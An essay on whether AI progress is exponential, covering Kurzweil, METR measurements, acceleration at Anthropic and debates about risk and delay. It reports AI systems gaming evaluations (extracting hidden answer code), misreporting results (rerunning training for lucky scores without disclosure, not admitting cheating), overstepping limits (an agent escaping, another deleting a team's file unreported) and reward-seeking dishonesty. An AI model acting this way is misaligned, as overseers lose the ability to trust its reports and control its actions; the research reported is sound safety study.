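The company leaders differ most from Kurzweil in what they expect to drive progress. Kurzweil fitted self-improving machines into a curve he had drawn from a century of computing prices. The company leaders start from AI that helps with AI research. Altman called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in 2025, and Hassabis spoke to Axios of "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive. prinz quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying he had begun to see "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. These accounts are much closer to I. J. Good's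 intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's law, although a soft or larval version still needs people to run it.

The two versions can differ greatly. In 2025 Altman wrote that scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI. At that rate, ten years of research would take three to five years. He also imagined doing it in a month, which would require researchers to work 120 times faster. Coding agents alone could not achieve that if experiments, computing power or human decisions still took up even a hundredth of the original time. AI would have to do nearly all of the research before the loop worked as Good described.

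The order of events has also changed. Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan the brain and so reveal how to write intelligent software. Companies found another way to build that software, and in December 2026 Altman listed nanobots among the things that the next generation of models might invent.

The new account is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could plot the price of computing and argue with Kurzweil about the result. But a few companies hold the best evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, and they have commercial reasons to publish some of it and keep the rest secret.

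On the other hand, a loop inside a few companies is easier to control than a trend across the whole economy. In Kurzweil's account, progress comes through thousands of small, profitable steps, so nobody is in a position to halt it. If progress depends instead on a handful of laboratories with enormous computers, those laboratories and the states they operate in can decide how fast to go. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped, and that Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards the same month.

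The same concentration makes it possible for one company to take control. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman told his staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. At the time, the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence.

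Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones. They accept Vinge's point about competition but not his conclusion that it makes a halt impossible. Shared limits would also suit a company that is already ahead, since they could make it harder for rivals to catch up. This makes the details important, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that did not.

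## Is technological growth exponential?

Kurzweil's law, Andreessen's techno-capital machine and the AI companies' research loop all depend on feedback, in which better technology speeds up the next improvement. Feedback does not guarantee exponential growth, because the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is and whether it stays strong once people have made the easy improvements. The outcome can also differ between computing power, AI abilities and the economy, though people who argue about the singularity often treat them as one thing.

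### The strength of the feedback

Let *x* be the level of a technology, such as the computing power that a dollar buys. A simple equation for its growth is

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*ᵃ,

which makes the rate of progress equal to a constant, *k*, times the current level raised to the power *a*. The exponent *a* measures the strength of the feedback. Below 1, the percentage improvement shrinks as the technology advances, so growth is slower than exponential. At exactly 1 it stays the same, which is exponential growth and the case Kurzweil starts from. Above 1 it rises until *x* becomes infinite on a finite date.

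Suppose three technologies all start at a level of 1 and initially grow at 7 per cent a year, so *k* = 0.07. With *a* = ½ the solution is (1 + 0.035*t*)², with *a* = 1 it is e^(0.07*t*), and with *a* = 1½ it is 1/(1 − 0.035*t*)².

| Years | *a* = ½ | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 28 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 33 | infinite since year 28.6 |
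| 100 | 20 | 1,097 | infinite since year 28.6 |

*Level of each technology, starting from 1.*

After ten years, the three are still so close that errors in the data could hide the differences between them. Most measurements of modern AI cover less than ten years.

A good fit over a long period does not guarantee that a trend will continue either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reported in *Science* that world population over the previous two thousand years fitted a curve with an exponent of about 2. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about ten years of the paper, so the date passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

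### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, compiled the fifteen lists of great events that Kurzweil used in his chart of accelerating milestones, but he drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modis holds that growth in nature and in markets follows S-curves, and that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. He thought the pace of change was near its peak at the end of the twentieth century and would then decline.

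The early part of an S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. The percentage by which a standard S-curve falls below the exponential it started on equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, it is 1 per cent below the exponential. At 10 per cent, after more than three further doublings, it is still only 10 per cent below. Few measurements of technology are accurate enough to reveal a gap that small, and growth is already slowing by the time the difference is obvious.

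Kurzweil replied that Modis was describing the life of a single technology, and that growth across successive S-curves stays exponential. Modis thinks this overall growth follows a larger S-curve. Neither can settle the question with the data they share, because an exponential and the lower half of a large enough S-curve look alike.

Modis's method has its own weakness, because a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling before growth reaches it. He forecast that the share of Americans using the internet would level off at about 72 per cent, but it reached about 92 per cent. He was right that growth would level off, but it had to, since a share can't exceed 100 per cent. Computing power and scientific knowledge have no such obvious limit, so their ceilings are much harder to estimate.

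### Harder ideas and slower industries

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing productivity's growth rate by the number of researchers. In the United States, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. Growth stayed fairly steady only because the country kept adding researchers. At that rate, the same percentage growth requires eight times as many researchers after 39 years, or three halvings.

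Computer chips are Kurzweil's best case, but their progress has also required growing research effort. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held over those decades because the industry paid for the additional researchers.

Their figures also imply a value for the exponent. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, so each 1 per cent rise in density made further percentage gains about 0.2 per cent harder to achieve. With a fixed number of researchers, *a* would be about 0.8, and growth would be just below exponential. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew far more slowly while research productivity fell at a similar rate. The same calculation gives an *a* of about −2, which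 means economic growth would fade quickly if the number of researchers stayed fixed.

This is evidence against a law that drives progress by itself, but it is also the best argument for expecting AI to change the pattern. If computers did the research on chips, and the amount of research grew in proportion to chip density, the exponent would rise by 1, from 0.8 to 1.8. Growth would then accelerate toward infinity until some physical limit stopped it, much as I. J. Good expected. But chip research also needs factories, machines and experiments, which faster thinking does not multiply, so the argument holds only to the extent that computers can replace every scarce part of the work.

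Peter Thiel attributes slow growth to slow progress outside computing. In essays and talks from around 2011, he argued that since about 1970 progress had been fast in "bits" (computing) and slow in "atoms" (energy, transport and most of medicine). After Concorde retired in 2003, airline passengers flew no faster than they had in the 1960s. He puts much of the blame on regulation and a loss of ambition. If he is right, changing the rules could speed these industries up again, though the effect would be temporary if Bloom and his colleagues are right.

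Thiel overstates the contrast, since the price of solar panels, a physical technology, fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. But he identifies a real problem for Kurzweil, whose best data cover only computing. Someone can accept those data and still expect houses, aircraft and power stations to improve slowly.

Fast growth in one industry also doesn't have to spread to the rest of the economy, as William Nordhaus showed when he asked whether an economic singularity was approaching. Suppose people spend a tenth of their income on computing, its price halves, and they respond by buying 50 per cent more of it. Their spending on computing falls by a quarter, to under 8 per cent of all their spending. The faster computing improves, the less it matters to overall growth, which then depends on the slow industries. For growth to explode, information and machines have to replace other things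 easily enough that their share of the economy rises.

Nordhaus derived several tests from this. Before a singularity, productivity growth should accelerate, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, which would include the intelligent machines. He found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data mostly predate large language models, so they can't rule out a recent change, but his tests are still the right ones for claims that a singularity is visible in the economy.

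### Kurzweil's forecasting record

In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86 per cent. He had to decide what the vague ones meant, and he had an interest in judging them correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He divided the forecasts into separate statements, and the volunteers rated each one on a scale from true to false, with a middle option for statements they could not decide. They judged fewer than half to be true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with more volunteers for the book's 2019 forecasts, they rated more than half as plainly false and only about a quarter as true or weakly true. Hostility to Kurzweil probably doesn't explain the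 low scores, because Armstrong recruited volunteers through LessWrong, where readers tend to take such forecasts seriously.

Counts like these give every prediction equal weight, but many of the failures concern how people would use gadgets, and the argument of Kurzweil's books doesn't depend on those. A more important failure concerns the computing curve. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 performed roughly 10¹³ standard calculations per second, about 2,000 times fewer.

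Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Chips have improved faster on the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, but on the standard measure, progress has slowed since Kurzweil reported a doubling every year. He had predicted double exponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter.

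Kurzweil's most famous forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, looks more reasonable today than most experts would have expected in 1999. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a character. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews. Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of computing, but companies made up the difference by buying far more of it, which is also why Shane Legg's even odds on human-level AI by 2028 have held up.

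### Computing power and task length

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. The leading models of 2026 seem to have stayed close to that trend. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, cheaper chips contribute a factor of only 1.3 a year. The other factor, about 3.4, comes mostly from using more chips for longer. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run would spend more than $450 billion on one five years later. This growth is exponential, but it depends on investors as much as on engineers and can't continue for long unless revenue from AI covers the spending.

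More computing power doesn't translate directly into more ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of ability over time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". METR first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a twelve-hour horizon would therefore fail about half the time on tasks that take people twelve hours, and its own working time may be different.

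*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the best model's horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings, in about four years. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, but METR made the measurements.

The trend also became steeper. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates from a later version of the data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. An exponent above 1 would make percentage growth rise like this, but the post attributes the change to training with reinforcement learning. Companies could scale up this training quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budget, and the post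 predicts that growth will slow once it uses a large part. On that account, the steeper trend is the start of a new S-curve rather than a sign of runaway feedback. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that forecasters strongly disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that their predictions differ enormously as a result.

The measurements have also become harder to make. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

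In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, rather than on tasks like choosing a promising research direction.

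Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or less than two years at a doubling every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and the set of tasks is not fixed, because employees give an AI harder work as they come to trust it.

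In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to calling any of this exponential, which is that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. A benchmark may show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Whether growth is exponential can even depend on the choice of scale. A horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially in hours, but linearly if ability is scored by the number of doublings. Sam Altman's claim that intelligence is the logarithm of the resources behind it uses the second kind of scale. The exponent *a* is therefore meaningful for dollars, calculations or hours, but not for "intelligence" until somebody defines its unit.

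### The acceleration at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most direct published evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

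METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

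The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The estimate also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI was already improving fastest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, although Anthropic did not pay for the work.

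Even a well-supported doubling of speed would not show that growth is faster than exponential. A company that adopts a useful tool may work twice as fast from then on but never speed up further. An intelligence explosion requires each gain in ability to speed up research enough that the next gain comes sooner. METR has published one measurement of the acceleration, but testing for an explosion requires several over time.

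*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could do a whole research project by themselves. The researchers chose a recent training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen it 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and asked each to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. That fell to 15 per cent after adjusting for much slower training, and the technique seems to have been copied from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

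Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Neither properly explained the repeated runs in its write-up. Newer models also failed to match the human technique, even though they had probably learned about it in training, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

This was a test of one technique, and Owen and Bye expect scores to improve quickly. The result is compatible with METR's finding, because a team may work twice as fast when people choose the ideas and check the results while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. But if AI can't do the choosing and checking, those steps limit how much faster the research can go. In the growth equation, the missing skill keeps the exponent down, and nobody knows how soon AI will acquire it.

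### The forecasters

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. The group moved its forecasts to later dates, then reversed the change because of the METR assessment.

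Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. They all now expect that, unless people deliberately slow development, at some point in 2027 a leading company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human ones. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will do virtually every task better than top experts.

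They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress gives the second half of 2027, and extending what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027, or a later date if they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May. These estimates are not fully independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the update. METR's central estimate is a twofold acceleration, but it said that 1.3 would not surprise it. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI's share of the acceleration is the same, AI adds only about 30 per cent as much speed as it would at twofold. The group deserves credit for grading its own forecasts in public, but changing them this much because of one uncertain number suggests that the model doesn't narrow the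 range of dates very much.

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were mostly too optimistic, but recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. In the Planned Obsolescence blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits predictions made in mid-January for the rest of the year. By early March, the forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later decided that this prediction had failed, though on closer inspection the case was less clear.

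Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines an earlier survey of 421 people, most of whom expected powerful AI soon. Their median forecast for the best score in 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were also close on most other benchmarks, but they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6 per cent did. Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biology.

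These results show that AI has often advanced faster than well-informed people expected, which is a good reason to doubt claims that rapid progress is implausible. They don't show which curve AI is following. Cautious forecasts would have been too low whether the exponent was 1 or 1½, and also if AI was in the steep middle of an S-curve.

### From abilities to effects

Revenue is the measure closest to the economy. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. This is faster than exponential, but Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. This could happen without either company's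 growth accelerating.

AI revenue can't keep growing fivefold every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together taking in $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. If that grew fivefold every year, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy, a little over $100 trillion a year, in a little over five years. Either AI revenue growth slows, or AI makes the world economy grow at an unprecedented rate. American income per person has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, through electricity, cars and computers, but only by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it every 35 years.

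The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the first outcome. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI is a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly it affects society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise both the AI leaders who expect superintelligence to remove this limit and the critics who treat existing institutions as fixed.

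Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them on patients for years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of these tests and whether regulators could work differently, while defenders of the status quo often stop at the delay. On this view, the pace of progress is partly a political choice, which both Kurzweil's curve and simple appeals to bottlenecks leave out.

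Software development has fewer legal obstacles than medicine, but even in software, faster work doesn't always lead to more results. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study reported by Ars Technica in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. A company could remove that bottleneck by having AI review the code, but models misrepresented their own results in Epoch AI's experiment, which is a reason to keep human reviewers.

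The argument that institutions slow technological growth is strongest where a mistake can hurt someone or the law requires a person's approval. It is weaker inside an AI company, where researchers can adopt a new tool the day it works and no regulator has to approve the next experiment. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, so they plan to test claims about it repeatedly. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most other tests cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about research as a whole.

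AI abilities could therefore grow very fast in a few laboratories while hospitals, courts and building sites change at their usual speed. This could count as a singularity for people who define it by what machines can do, but it would disappoint those who expected it to cure diseases within a few years. People outside the laboratories would also have little experience with the new systems, which would be far more capable than the ones they had learned to use.

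## Where the goals and attitudes to risk part

People can agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect machines far more intelligent than people, but Kurzweil looks forward to merging with them and Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on building them. Their disagreement is partly about what people should want and how much they should risk to get it, so better forecasts alone would not settle it.

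| Position | Goal | Expected outcome by default | View of delay | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Merge with machines and outgrow biology | Good, with some harm on the way | Wrong for whole fields, right for a few dangerous designs | Many developers, under some regulation |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Keep humanity alive, and build superintelligence only once it is safe | Everyone dies | Essential, with no end date | Governments, by treaty |
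| Ord | Protect humanity's long-term future | Probably survival, but a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from AI | Worthwhile if the great powers agree | Governments, by agreement |
| Land | None for people | Machines replace people | Futile | Nobody |
| Founders of e/acc | Larger and more intelligent civilisations, human or not | Good, if competition is free | Harmful | Markets |
| Andreessen | Growth and wealth for people | Good, with machines as tools | Costs lives | Markets |
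| Buterin | Safety without concentrated power | Uncertain | Useful in an emergency | As many people as possible |
| Altman | Abundance, with people in control | Uncertain without limits | Useful at agreed thresholds | Companies and governments, through shared limits |
| Amodei | Much faster progress in science and medicine | Large benefits, with risks that depend on people's choices | Useful for short periods, but a complete stop would fail | Democratic governments |

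*The main positions, in their holders' latest statements.*

### Does intelligence bring good aims?

Anyone who welcomes a superintelligence without knowing how to control it has to hope that its goals will be acceptable. Yudkowsky had that hope at seventeen and later gave it up. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains why the hope might fail: nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. The thesis is only a claim about possible minds, but experiments can show what happens to actual models as training makes them more capable.

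In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave exactly like one that tries to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two models apart (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

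Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The same model could therefore look honest or dishonest, depending on what it believed would score well.

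These versions had no safety training, unlike the o3 that customers used, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Later versions also differed from earlier ones in ways other than intelligence. But the result counts against the idea that a model will adopt its makers' aims simply by becoming more capable. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training that taught it to cheat. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

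But more capable models do not always behave worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

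Some of the strongest models cheated least, so developers can probably train away much of this behaviour. But a low rate might also mean that a model recognised the test. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote the code users would prefer.

Results also depend on the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Questioning the models afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that they did not consistently admit to attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time, though some models may have misunderstood the rules.

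In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reviews evidence of this kind about its own models and concludes that severe misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the developers intend, is very unlikely to be widespread in a model's behaviour without the company knowing. In METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. That reason will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed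 the review, but it removed nothing.

None of this shows what goals a superintelligence would have. Cheating on a coding task doesn't show that a model aims to harm people, and better graders might stop the cheating. Good behaviour proves little either, because a model waiting for Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would also behave well. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment is limited partly because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

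The experiments undermine the belief that good aims come automatically with intelligence. Someone could reply that today's models are not yet intelligent enough to see what is right. But then no test on a weaker system could count against the belief, and people would learn whether it was true only after building the machine. Developers could get better evidence by using a weaker model to predict how a stronger one will behave, then checking the prediction. A long record of accurate predictions would support the more hopeful safety researchers, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

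### Must humans remain?

Even if developers could give a superintelligence any aims they liked, they would still have to decide whether the future should include people. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk reportedly quarrelled over this in about 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue at a party in California and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk asked how he could be so sure that they would not destroy everything people care about. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is made of silicon instead of carbon. Musk has often retold the story, but Page has said little about it in public, so Page's side comes mostly from other people.

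Page's charge comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, whichever species feels it. If machines can suffer, then by the same reasoning their interests count too, but humans are not obliged to make way for them. Someone can believe that all human lives have equal value without accepting replacement by other humans. Likewise, Musk could grant that a digital mind matters as much as his own and still object to the death of eight billion people.

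Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends succession as something people should prepare for. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see such machines as offspring and be proud of them. Even if succession is inevitable, that is not a reason to hurry it. His claim about power is also open to doubt, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries, though a much larger gap in ability could matter more.

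A LessWrong post, *AI 161 part 2 every debate on AI*, quotes a blunter defender, Michael Druggan. When someone told him they would prefer their child to live, he called that selfish. He then explained that he sees no benefit in extinction itself, and that in his ideal future humans and superintelligence live together peacefully, but he thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to be worth the risk.

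That value depends on what the superintelligence is like. If it felt nothing, or wanted only to make paperclips, it would fail by Druggan's standards as well as Musk's. People who hope for worthy successors therefore need alignment research as much as people who hope to stay in control, and they also need a way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Their goal gives them little reason to race, because a bad successor would also ruin the future they value.

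Kurzweil's merger seems to avoid the choice only if people can keep up with AI, because they would then become the new beings instead of giving way to them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that even Musk, who backs the same technology, expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors".

Even someone who does not rank humans above machines has a reason to prefer human control, because it is easier to reverse. People who stay in charge can decide a century from now to merge with their machines or hand the world over to them. If machines replace people too early, nobody will be left to reconsider. Page's side could answer that keeping conscious minds under permanent control would be a form of slavery. That objection is serious, but it is a better reason to delay building such minds than to let them take over.

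### What a year's delay costs

Waiting is also harmful, because people die while they wait. The assumption most generous to Marc Andreessen, who counts such deaths as murder, is that AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. On that assumption, with eight billion people alive, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 of a percentage point.

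If a trillion future lives also count, a cut of 0.006 of a point is enough. A trillion is a modest figure by longtermist standards. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in less than 8,000 years.

In general, a year's delay is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least *D*/*N*, where *D* is the number of deaths AI would prevent in a year and *N* is the number of lives extinction would take. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

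| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only living people count | 0.75 points |
| The same, but each future life counts for 1% of a living person's | 0.33 points |
| The same, but AI adds 10 years to each life it saves, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| The same, but AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
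| AI ends all deaths, and a trillion future lives count in full | 0.006 points |

*Each row starts from 60 million deaths a year and eight billion living people.*

The choice of whose lives count changes the answer by far the most, about 125-fold. The row on years of life matters because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases but did not stop ageing, each might gain about a decade, while extinction would take several decades from the average person. If AI stopped ageing, everybody could gain centuries, and the answer would return to about 0.75.

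Bostrom's 2026 model requires a bigger cut, about two percentage points when the risk is 20 per cent, because it averages the death rate over the remaining lives of people alive today. That average is higher than the death rate for the coming year, about one in 133, because most people are far from old.

The number of lives lost to a delay depends more on whether it stops medical progress than on how soon the cures arrive. Even if cures reach patients ten years after the AI does, delaying the AI by a year still delays them by a year. But a pause on the most general systems could leave narrower medical AI in use, and would then cause far fewer deaths than calculated.

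The total risk also matters less than how much a delay would reduce it. Someone who thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone has no reason to wait another year if the year would not change those odds. But if they put the risk at 2 per cent and think a year's work would halve it, they should wait, even if they count only people alive today.

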